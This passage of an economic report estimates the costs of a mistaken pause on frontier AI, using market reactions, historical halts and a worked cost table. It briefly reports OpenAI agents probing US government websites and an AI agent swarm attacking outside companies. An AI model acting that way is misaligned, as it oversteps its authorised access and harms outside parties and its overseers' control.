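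These positions cannot be averaged into a single cost, but an estimator can work out how costly falling behind would have to be to outweigh a pause's other losses. In the invented accounting from the first section, those other losses came to $430 billion. If a pause carries a 25 percent chance of falling behind, the expected strategic loss exceeds that total once falling behind costs more than $1.72 trillion, or about 6 percent of a year's US output. Someone who expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage will put the cost far above that threshold, while someone who expects a few months of lost software sales will put it far below.

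### The lead in the two kinds of false alarm

Much of that disagreement arises because estimators have different kinds of false alarm in mind. If no takeoff was under way, China's catching up would mean stronger competition for American companies and some help for China's military, much as in other advanced technologies. Chinese models have at times since 2023 trailed American ones by only four months, and the United States has widened its lead again each time.

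If a takeoff was real and would have gone well, losing the same number of months would matter far more. In Gan's scenario, a six-month lead at the start of takeoff equals about 6 percent of the distance to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. At the end of takeoff, progress is much faster and a six-month lead equals 71 percent of that distance, so one country would have the finished system when the other was less than a third of the way there.

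The strategic loss is also larger if the pause was a mistake than if the danger was real. If the danger was real, a rival that raced ahead could lose control of its AI, and everyone would suffer, including the rival. In a benign takeoff, the rival keeps control and can use the AI as it likes.

### Competition among companies

A pause also affects competition inside the country that orders it. Some critics argue that a freeze would entrench the largest companies, because they already have the best models and newcomers could not train better ones. That depends on what the order forbids. If nobody may train a new model, the ranking stays the same and the leaders can raise prices. If the order forbids only models stronger than today's best, smaller companies can catch up. Since open-weight models trail the best models by about four months, customers might have a free substitute well within a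 year, and prices would probably fall.

Compliance costs can also favour large companies. Alexander estimates that testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of a training run that costs $25 billion or more. A company with a $100 million training budget would have to spend a quarter of it on the same tests. He is more worried about rules for the businesses that use AI, where the paperwork could leave whole markets to one large firm with good lawyers.

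The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on research compute treats all frontier companies equally, whereas having assessors judge each company's risk would let the government punish a company it dislikes.

Higher prices mostly transfer money from customers to shareholders. If a freeze let companies charge an extra $20 billion a year, a national estimate should count only the value of what customers stopped buying because of the higher price. An estimate for customers alone should also include the extra money they paid.

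## What has been measured when a technology was halted

Most of the loss estimates in the earlier sections come from models, because no government has yet ordered a long halt to frontier AI. But investors have reacted to the prospect of one, and Italy went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Economists have also measured what people lost when governments shut nuclear reactors and kept a genetically modified crop off the market.

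### The market on 14 September 2026

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a slowdown before markets reopened. On Monday the Nasdaq index fell as much as 1.3 percent before closing down 0.6 percent (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, lost 3.4 percent. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent. South Korea's main index fell 3.3 percent because its two largest companies make memory chips.

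Shares in some of the biggest spenders on AI rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta 1.4 percent. The sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed 2.79 percent higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have. Shares in software companies such as Adobe and Autodesk also rose. They had fallen earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their customers.

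Price movements like these reveal what investors expect to happen to profits, weighted by how likely they think a slowdown is:

> Fall in price = rise in the chance of a slowdown × loss of value if it happens

Suppose the calls for a slowdown caused all of Nvidia's 3.4 percent fall. If they raised investors' estimate of the chance of a slowdown by 10 percentage points, investors expected a slowdown to remove 34 percent of Nvidia's value. If they raised it by 50 points, investors expected a slowdown to remove only about 7 percent. We can't tell from the share price which is correct. The estimated chance may not have risen much, since President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI, and Luria pointed out that the labs had not announced a halt to training.

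Other news also moved prices that day. Oil passed $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88 percent. SoftBank's investors learned that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. Amodei's essay was a warning as well as a proposal, so some investors may have sold because they believed AI had become dangerous. Their sales would not measure the cost of a mistaken pause, in which that danger is absent.

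Even a clean measurement would leave out most of the loss to society. Investors care about the profits a company can keep, so a delayed cancer drug affects its maker's share price only through lost sales, not through the years of life patients lose.

### Shareholders' losses and everyone's losses

Part of Nvidia's loss is a gain for its customers, who keep the money they would have spent. In an invented example, cloud companies are about to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chips would provide services worth $8 billion that the cloud companies' customers could not otherwise have had. They would also help each company take some customers from its rivals, which is why the companies are willing to pay $10 billion.

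If a slowdown lets all the companies cancel their chip orders together, the chipmaker loses $7 billion in profit. The buyers save $10 billion and forgo $8 billion from services, so they gain $2 billion. The economy as a whole loses $5 billion, which is the $8 billion of services minus the $3 billion of labour and materials freed for other uses. Using the chipmaker's loss as the estimate would overstate the total by $2 billion. The total loss would exceed $5 billion if customers valued the services at more than they would have paid, or if the chipmaker's workers could not find other jobs.

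A fall in share prices can also cause real losses because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in wealth would cut yearly consumption by about 2 cents per dollar lost, or $200 billion, which is 0.65 percent of US output. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic of 2.7 cents per dollar, which would make the cut $270 billion. An estimate of the loss to society should not include the $10 trillion itself, because it is mostly a change in what people would pay for claims on future profits, and an estimate that includes the delayed output already counts the real part of those profits.

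### How much US growth depends on AI investment

In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* quoted David Sacks as saying that stopping AI progress would be equivalent to halting the US economy. Some widely cited figures seem to support him. The investment firm Apollo, in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, attributes 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2 percent growth over three quarters to AI investment. The consultancy Deloitte attributes about half of US growth since 2025 to AI-driven technology investment. But Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to growth in 2025 close to zero.

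Much of the disagreement is about imports. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change. Dividing AI investment by GDP growth without subtracting the imports gives a large share, which is a poor estimate of what the country would lose if the spending stopped.

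According to Gizmodo, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. A year later, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the data centre boom. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that companies spent 75 percent of this on imports, which leaves domestic spending of about 0.3 percent of GDP, and the model also estimated that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the effect of higher share prices brought the total to 0.6 percent.

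In the same model, if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. With output at $30.6 trillion, the economy would be about $150 billion smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and $230 billion smaller after two. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics, a research firm, puts the loss at about 0.3 points of growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a higher estimate, that AI investment and spending driven by share gains together add more than a point to growth. Even losing that much would slow the US economy considerably without halting it.

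These estimates cover demand and leave out AI's effect on overall productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that this effect has been small so far and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. The omission therefore matters little for the recent past but a great deal for the future, since the large losses in the section on economic growth come from productivity gains that AI has not yet produced.

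The demand figures could overstate the effect of a pause. In Furman's model, the economy is already at full employment with inflation above target, so the Federal Reserve has raised interest rates to restrain other spending. Over the past year, nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent. If AI investment dropped, lower interest rates could revive some of that construction. Furman's figures also describe the end of the whole AI boom, but most of the boom might continue if only training stopped. Stephen Brown, also of Capital Economics, expects developers to finish projects they have started as long as customers keep buying AI services.

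The estimates could also be too low, Econbrowser warns, if falling share prices disrupt financial markets and lead households and companies to spend less. The Federal Reserve's model treats busts as roughly the reverse of booms, but financial panics don't follow that pattern.

Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a pause. If that forecast is right, attributing the whole fall to a 2027 pause would overstate the pause's effect.

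A worldwide estimate has to include the losses that the American estimate excludes because the goods are imported. If American companies stop buying servers, mostly Asian factories lose the orders, and Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States.

### OpenAI's halts and the price of idle chips

OpenAI halted training in July and stopped training its latest models again on 25 September 2026, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

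An outsider can roughly estimate the cost of idle hardware from its purchase price. Suppose a company owns a $10 billion training cluster that newer chips will make obsolete in five years. The cluster loses $2 billion of value a year, or about $38 million a week, whether or not anyone uses it. A six-week halt would therefore waste about $230 million. If the company instead used the chips to serve customers or test safety measures, and that work was worth half as much as training, the loss would fall to $115 million.

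An estimate of a pause's cost can easily count idle computers twice. Suppose the models that a pause delays would have been worth $500 billion a year to their users, and the computers behind them cost $100 billion a year. If the company still pays for the computers during the pause, a one-year delay loses $500 billion. An estimator can reach that figure by counting the full $500 billion of benefits, or by subtracting computing costs from the benefits to get $400 billion, then adding $100 billion for the idle computers. Adding the $100 billion to the full benefits gives $600 billion, which overstates the loss by $100 billion.

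By these figures, a company that idles its chips for a few weeks loses hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the trillions that some estimates give for the losses from delayed growth or medicine.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, with hourly data on the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared the change in Italians' output with the change in other European countries, where ChatGPT was still available.

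Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian searches for tools that disguise a user's location, and more use of Tor, a network that does the same. Programmers had apparently regained access to ChatGPT within days.

Losing half of two days' work means losing one working day per programmer. The ban lasted about 18 working days, so an estimator who assumed the initial fall lasted the whole time would have predicted a loss of nine days.

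Even the one-day figure is doubtful. ChatGPT was only four months old, and half of all Italian programming is unlikely to have depended on it already. Some of the fall could reflect time spent looking for workarounds, and GitHub activity is a crude measure of work. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), weakens the result further. They used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

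Investors seem to have expected something worse. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology lost about 9 percent of their market value relative to less exposed ones. A month without a chatbot could hardly reduce all of a company's future profits by 9 percent, so either investors feared a much longer ban or something else caused the difference. Programmers recovered quickly despite the 9 percent loss, which is another reason not to infer a social cost from share prices.

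The ban cut off access to an existing model, so it is a guide to halts in deployment. Programmers could bypass it with tools that disguised their location, because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. If every frontier company stopped training, the loss would start later, because people would keep the tools they have. But they would have fewer ways to avoid it, because the new models would not exist anywhere.

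### The reactors shut after Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan stopped its other reactors over the following 14 months, and Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity. Economists have estimated the harm from both decisions before subtracting the harm from any accidents the shutdowns prevented. The harm from a mistaken pause on AI development has to be estimated the same way, because a pause in response to a false alarm would have no prevented accidents to subtract.

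In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effects of Japan's switch from nuclear electricity to imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions but much less in regions that had relied less on reactors. They used these differences to estimate how much the price increases reduced electricity use and how many more people died in cold weather where heating had become more expensive. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. The national figure would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere responded in the same way.

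The main difficulty is that the government was also urging people to save electricity when prices changed. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns raised deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning, and that such appeals explain most of the fall in electricity use. Some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices may therefore have been caused by the campaigns. But their count omits summer deaths and deaths from the extra air pollution, so the total number of deaths from the shutdown could well be higher.

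*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimate relies on a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records from power plants, that predicted how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

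The 2019 figures imply a cost of roughly $8 million per death. Valuing the same deaths at the US health department's current $14.1 million each would raise the total from $12 billion to about $19 billion. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of how many people a given amount of soot and sulphur kills.

A more basic objection is that it is uncertain what would have happened without the shutdown. Germany passed a law in 2002 to close its reactors gradually, and extended their lives only in late 2010, months before Fukushima. The 2011 shutdown removed many years of nuclear power compared with that extension, but far fewer compared with the 2002 plan, under which several of the oldest reactors were due to close soon. Jarvis and colleagues' hourly data are much better than anything available for AI, but their total still depends on which no-shutdown path the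 reader finds believable.

The death tolls from halting nuclear power don't apply to a pause on AI. People died because coal replaced the lost power or because they heated their homes less, and both can kill within months. If companies stop training new models, most people will keep using the old ones or do the work themselves. The closest parallel would be an order withdrawing an AI system that hospitals already relied on, where the harm would depend on what doctors used instead.

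### Golden Rice and the missing decade

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children, mostly in poor countries. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost because its farmers could not grow Golden Rice.

Wesseler and Zilberman used the length of the delay to infer what costs the Indian government perceived in approving the crop. In their model, a government unsure about a crop's risks has a reason to wait, because it may learn more and may not be able to undo an approval. It approves the crop only when the benefits exceed the perceived costs by a sufficient margin. They calculated that the government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year for a decade without approval to make sense. They also estimated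 that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over the decade.

The $199 million measures how seriously officials must have taken the objections, so it should not be quoted as the cost of the delay. At $282,000 per life year, the low US value in the section on medicine, the lost life years would be worth $395 billion, about 200 times the perceived costs over the decade. Valuing life years based on Indian incomes would make the $395 billion much smaller, but would not change the number of life years lost.

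Critics say Golden Rice wasn't ready. The first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers would want to grow. *Disembedding Grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) notes that Golden Rice was still yielding less than comparable local rice in Philippine field trials more than a decade after its invention. If the critics are right, opposition cannot have caused the whole delay, because a ban does no harm while a product is unfinished. Supporters of the rice reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding itself, so regulation was part of the reason the rice wasn't ready.

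The Philippines allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permission in 2024.

Estimates for AI medicine have the same problem with readiness, because much of the wait for a cure would be spent on trials and failed attempts with or without a pause.

### How long short halts last

People who propose a pause usually give its intended length. The record of other halts suggests treating that as a lower limit.

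| Halt | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, from July 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the risks at a meeting planned for early 1975 | 7 months, with US federal rules after 23 months |
| Germany's oldest reactors, from March 2011 | 3 months | Permanent |
| Experiments making bird flu more transmissible, from January 2012 | 60 days | 12 months |
| US funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous, from October 2014 | Until the government adopted a new policy | 38 months |
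| ChatGPT in Italy, from March 2023 | Until OpenAI met the regulator's demands | 4 weeks |

In the best-known case of scientists stopping voluntarily, Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues in 1974 to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. The dangers they had feared did not materialise, and the US government began relaxing its rules within a few years. The moratorium was plausibly a false alarm, although the precautions may be part of the reason no harm occurred.

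Researchers also found ways around the rules that followed the moratorium. Federal guidelines restricted work with natural human genes, so a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a young company competing with them, built its insulin genes from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded in 1978. No one knows how much sooner insulin would have arrived without the moratorium, but the intervals are short enough that the delay was probably a matter of months.

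The funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months, from 2014 to 2017, and applied to work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health exempted about half of the 21 affected projects, and privately funded laboratories could continue their work. A cost estimate that counted 38 months of the whole field's output as lost would therefore be much too high.

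Both halts with a fixed end date ran past it, although each extension required a new decision. The flu researchers extended their 60-day halt while governments worked out rules for the experiments, and the German government used its three-month halt to prepare a law that closed the reactors permanently. The shortest halt in the table had no end date. Italy's regulator gave OpenAI a list of demands that the company could meet within weeks, such as clearer privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. The funding pause, by contrast, depended on a policy that took advisers and agencies three years to write.

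Five famous cases are too few to give a meaningful average, and halts that ended on time may have attracted less attention. Still, how long a pause lasts may depend on who has to act to end it and whether they can tell when the condition for ending it has been met. If so, OpenAI's halts should be short, because the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. A government pause that lasts until scientists agree AI is safe looks more like the funding pause.

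When a pause overruns, the delay it causes grows faster than the pause itself, because growing compute makes up for a larger share of a short halt than of a long one. In Gan's scenario, a six-month halt to capability research at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by 2.4 months. If the halt lasted six times as long as planned, as the bird flu moratorium did, it would run for 36 months and cause a delay of 21.6 months, nine times as long.

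## Adding up one pause: a worked estimate and its range

Suppose the US government orders every American frontier company to stop training and research for 12 months, and the alarm that prompted the order proves false. On the assumptions below, Americans lose about $0.5 trillion if AI would have added modestly to growth, and $3.8 trillion if it would have greatly sped up growth and medical progress. They lose $26.5 trillion if a benign takeoff would have ended most disease and ageing. These losses range from less than 2 percent to 87 percent of a year's US output.

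### The pause and the three cases

Under the order, existing models stay on sale, and companies use the compute freed from research to serve customers. After 12 months they resume research at full speed. Chinese companies keep working throughout. The dollar figures cover only Americans, because they value health at what Americans would pay for it. The counts of deaths and life years cover the whole world. The estimate leaves out people who may never exist.

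The table lists the inputs. A (J) marks a figure that someone chose by judgment, or a model result that depends mainly on such choices.

| Input | Modest growth | Strong growth and medicine | Benign takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points AI would have added to yearly growth | 0.25 (J) | 1.8 | 28 (J) |
| How long the boost would have lasted | 10 years (J) | 10 years (J) | Permanently (J) |
| Capability delay | 9 months (J) | 6 months (J) | 5.2 months (J) |
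| Deaths AI would have prevented each year, worldwide | 50,000 (J) | 6.2 million (J) | Nearly all 62 million (J) |
| Years each patient would have gained | 10 (J) | 10 (J) | 1,400 (J) |
| Wait before treatments reach patients | 10 years (J) | 10 years (J) | None (J) |
| Chance that China overtakes | 50 percent (J) | 50 percent (J) | 50 percent (J) |
| Cost to Americans if it does | $0.2 trillion (J) | $2 trillion (J) | $20 trillion (J) |

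Only the 1.8-point figure is derived from an experiment. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either with the help of one of 13 language models or without any. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Merali calculates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, which is 1.8 percent a year.

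That figure is better suited to estimating the cost of a pause than most forecasts are, because it measures what newer models add. It is still uncertain, because the tasks took only about 26 minutes on average and people worked through a simple chatbot. AI helped much less with tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, but later models handle those tasks far better. On the other hand, Merali found that better models sped up people's work without improving its quality.

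Forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress fall on both sides of 1.8 points. The forecasting panel's economists expect growth that implies a boost of 1.5 points. Its AI experts expect growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. That implies a boost of 3.3 points.

The 0.25 points in the modest case are half of the forecasting panel's median boost, on the guess that adopting existing models would produce the other half anyway. The 28 points come from a model in which machines can do every job.

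The capability delays come from Gan's scenario, where a 12-month halt delays early models more than later ones. The modest case depends on the next few models, so the estimate uses a nine-month delay for it. Gan's scenario describes a takeoff, but the modest case has none, so the nine-month figure is little better than a guess.

### The losses

The first item in the estimate is lost output. At a 5 percent discount rate, delaying the modest boost by nine months costs 1.6 percent of a year's output, or $0.50 trillion. Delaying the strong boost by six months costs 8.4 percent, or $2.58 trillion.

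Merali's experiment allows a rough check on the modest figure of $0.50 trillion. When models arrive nine months late, AI-assisted work is about 6 percent slower than it would have been. In mid-2026 people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work. At that level of use, the loss would be $26 billion a year, or $0.26 trillion over ten years. If they used it for 12 percent, the loss would be $220 billion a year, or $2.2 trillion over ten years. The modest figure lies between these two totals.

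For the benign takeoff, where a fixed discount rate gives no finite loss, the estimate uses a utility curvature (*γ*) of 2. A 5.2-month delay then costs each American 0.39 of a year's consumption, or $5.29 trillion nationally. Keeping the fixed rate and assuming a ten-year burst of growth would give $165 trillion for the same delay.

The modest case includes one treatment that could prevent 500,000 deaths a year and has a 10 percent chance of working, so a nine-month delay leads to 37,500 expected deaths. In the strong case, AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, so a six-month delay leads to 3.1 million deaths. The estimate for the takeoff case is 27 million.

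About one in twenty people who die each year is American. Each life year is worth $282,000, and future life years are discounted at 3 percent. That rate is consistent with 5 percent for output, because the value of a life year rises with incomes, which grow at 2 percent. In the strong case, 155,000 Americans each lose ten years of life a decade from now, a loss of $0.32 trillion. In the takeoff case, 1.34 million Americans die during the delay, about 0.1 million of whom would have died anyway. The others lose just under 33 discounted years each, or about 40 million life years in total, worth $11.37 trillion.

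The strategic loss is the weakest part of the estimate. If China is equally likely to need anywhere from 6 to 18 months to catch up, a 12-month pause gives it an even chance of overtaking. The costs of being overtaken are invented, and they rise tenfold from case to case because a lead is worth more when the technology is more powerful.

The strategic loss also overlaps with the output loss. If China moves ahead in month seven, better models exist from then on, and Americans who are allowed to use them wait less. An estimator who assumes China overtakes early should therefore shorten the capability delay, unless the government bans Chinese models.

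### What the pause still yields

The gains from a mistaken pause are harder to price than the losses, and nobody has measured any of them in dollars. The figures here add up to $134 billion, and each includes a guess.

Wider use of existing models is probably the largest gain. In Gan's model, giving customers all the compute raises the value of their services by 49 percent. If Americans' AI services are worth $200 billion a year, an invented figure, the gain is $98 billion. That gain depends on a well-prepared pause order. The AI Futures Project warns that in an international pause without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. If 80 percent were shut down and the rest served customers, the same model would give a loss of $67 billion.

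This estimate includes no benefit from safety research, because counting that as well as the extra customer services would count the same freed compute twice. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed when all the compute serves customers, and at about 2.2 times its usual speed when the freed research compute goes to safety.

Even with the compute, the gain would be hard to value. In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk of catastrophe, a rate fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. In a false alarm that risk was zero, so removing a share of it is worth nothing. The research then has value only if its methods also make ordinary products more reliable or prevent smaller accidents.

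The only published figure for the size of such an accident comes from Amodei, who worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked outside companies in July could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability. If the pause removes a 10 percent chance of $300 billion in damage, the expected gain is $30 billion. An estimator can count this gain only if the alarm was about something else, because if it was about swarms and a swarm would have attacked, the pause was not a mistake.

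A pause could increase or reduce misuse, so the estimate counts its net effect on misuse as zero. A pause keeps stronger models from criminals, but Bostrom notes that it also prolongs exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have reduced.

The value of having more time to adapt can only be estimated indirectly. Karger and colleagues asked economists what a retraining programme would do in a world of rapid AI progress. The economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to growth and bring 2.76 million more people into the labour force, but gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. An extra 0.2 percent of output for one year is worth $61 billion. If a pause gives the government time to act and the 10 percent chance still applies, the expected gain is $6 billion.

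Firms may also use the pause to reorganise. Noahpinion recommends moving resources from the riskiest research to spreading the benefits of existing AI, but leaves open whether pacing is worth its downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. The total includes no figure for faster reorganisation, because firms would have done much of it without a pause.

### The completed table

The table adds $10 billion for restarting research, another judgment. Dollar figures are in trillions.

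| | Modest growth | Strong growth and medicine | Benign takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability delay | 9 months (J) | 6 months (J) | 5.2 months (J) |
| Extra deaths, worldwide | 37,500 (J) | 3.1 million (J) | 27 million (J) |
| Life years lost, worldwide | 375,000 (J) | 31 million (J) | 34 billion (J) |
| Output lost | $0.50 (J) | $2.58 (J) | $5.29 (J) |
| Americans' lost life years | Under $0.01 (J) | $0.32 (J) | $11.37 (J) |
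| Restarting | $0.01 (J) | $0.01 (J) | $0.01 (J) |
| Strategic loss | $0.10 (J) | $1.00 (J) | $10.00 (J) |
| **Gross cost** | $0.61 | $3.91 | $26.67 |
| Gains from the pause | $0.13 (J) | $0.13 (J) | $0.13 (J) |
| **Net cost** | $0.48 | $3.78 | $26.54 |

The gains offset more than a fifth of the gross cost in the modest case, but only half a percent in the takeoff case. Estimating them carefully is therefore important if progress is expected to be ordinary, but they are almost negligible if a takeoff is expected.

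The table leaves out some losses. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. For a false alarm this could be a serious loss, but estimating it requires knowing how likely a later, real danger is and how much harm it would do. He also lists recession and general pessimism among the possible effects. A recession would add to the lost output, but the total above doesn't include one because companies keep buying chips and serving customers in this version of the pause.

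### Errors that inflate the total

The easiest error is to count health twice. Some published values of faster growth, such as Clancy's, already include longer lives. An estimator who uses such a value for the growth loss and then adds the deaths at $14.1 million each counts the same patients twice. In the strong case, this adds $1.6 trillion after discounting and raises the net cost from $3.8 trillion to $5.4 trillion.

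Adding falls in share prices causes a larger error, because the output row already includes the real part of the shareholders' loss. If the pause takes $10 trillion off the stock market, adding that to the modest case gives $10.5 trillion, 22 times the correct figure. This method can even make a delay look like a gain to society. When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

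Assuming that the pause delays capabilities by its full length raises the cost estimate in the modest case by a third, to $0.64 trillion. The estimate rises to $6.6 trillion in the strong case and $48 trillion in the takeoff case. The overestimate grows with the power of the AI because a halt delays the strongest models least.

People also mistakenly weight the benefits of a takeoff by the probability of ordinary progress. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that AI is an ordinary technology, concludes that the alarm is 90 percent likely to be false, and multiplies the takeoff loss by 90 percent to get $23.9 trillion. That 90 percent is the probability of the modest loss. Even if the remaining 10 percent is entirely the probability of a benign takeoff, the expected loss is $3.1 trillion, so the critic's figure is nearly eight times too high.

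### Which assumptions move the total most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. Each assumption has two ratios of highest to lowest total, and the table ranks the assumptions by the larger one. Dollar figures are again in trillions, and every range is a judgment.

| Assumption | Range | Strong case ($3.8) | Takeoff case ($26.5) | Highest total divided by lowest |
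|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of false alarm | Modest growth to benign takeoff | $0.5 to $26.5 | $0.5 to $26.5 | 56 |
| Whether growth gains last | Ten years or permanent | $3.8 to $24 | $26.3 to $26.5 | 6.4 |
| Capability delay from a 12-month pause | 2 to 15.7 months | $1.8 to $8.4 | $16 to $60 | 4.5 |
| Chance that the pause lasts fifty years | 0 to 5 percent | $3.8 to $11 | $27 to $76 | 3.0 |
| Chance that China overtakes | 0 to 100 percent | $2.8 to $4.8 | $17 to $37 | 2.2 |
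| Discount rate, after subtracting growth | 1.5 to 5 percent | $3.5 to $4.0 | $22 to $38 | 1.7 |
| Years each patient gains | 5 to 25, or 20 to 1,400 in a takeoff | $3.6 to $4.3 | $21 to $27 | 1.3 |

The estimate depends far more on the kind of false alarm than on any other input. An estimator who can improve only one input should therefore look for evidence about whether a takeoff was under way.

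Whether growth gains last matters in the strong case but not in the takeoff case. With a *γ* of 2, ten years of explosive growth already make people so rich that further growth adds little.

Each month of pause delays capabilities by between a sixth of a month, if the takeoff would have been long, and 1.3 months, if investors stop building data centres. A waiting period can cause a longer delay, which Gould and Bostock's results put at about two days for each day of waiting.

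Length of life ranks last among the assumptions only because of the discount rate. At 3 percent, 1,400 years of life are worth about twice as much as 20. Without discounting, they are worth 70 times as much. The takeoff total then runs from $23 trillion to $505 trillion, a ratio of 22, which moves length of life from last place to second. Changing one assumption at a time misses such interactions, so an estimator should also change the discount rate and length of life together.

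The chance of being overtaken looks unimportant partly because the estimate fixes the cost of being overtaken at $2 trillion, an invented figure. Raising that figure to $20 trillion brings the strong case to $12.8 trillion, which is higher than it would be if being overtaken were certain but still cost $2 trillion.

Some people would put the chance of a lasting halt far above 5 percent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause probably means an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress, because rising investment drives most short-run progress and will be hard to restart once it loses momentum. If a ten-year winter has a 50 percent chance, the strong case costs $28 trillion instead of $3.8 trillion, and the other items in the ranking matter little by comparison.

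That probability seems too high for this pause. Companies would keep earning money from existing models and would know when research would resume, so investors would have reasons to stay. The argument is much stronger against a pause with no end date.

### Weighting the cases

Averaging the three cases requires a probability for each. Karger and colleagues found that economists give a 14 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47 percent to moderate progress, which leaves 39 percent for slow progress. The economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are closest to the modest case. Rapid progress mostly fits the strong case, since their 80 percent range for growth under rapid progress stops at 7 percent a year. Suppose a tenth of the rapid-progress probability goes to a benign takeoff.

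Bayesian Investor, the panel member who expected growth of 32 percent a year, gave slow progress a 3 percent chance, moderate progress 48 percent and rapid progress 49 percent. Growth forecasts that high make it reasonable to match the three levels of progress, in order, to the three cases.

| | Economists | Bayesian Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth | 86 percent (J) | 3 percent (J) |
| Strong growth and medicine | 12.6 percent (J) | 48 percent (J) |
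| Benign takeoff | 1.4 percent (J) | 49 percent (J) |
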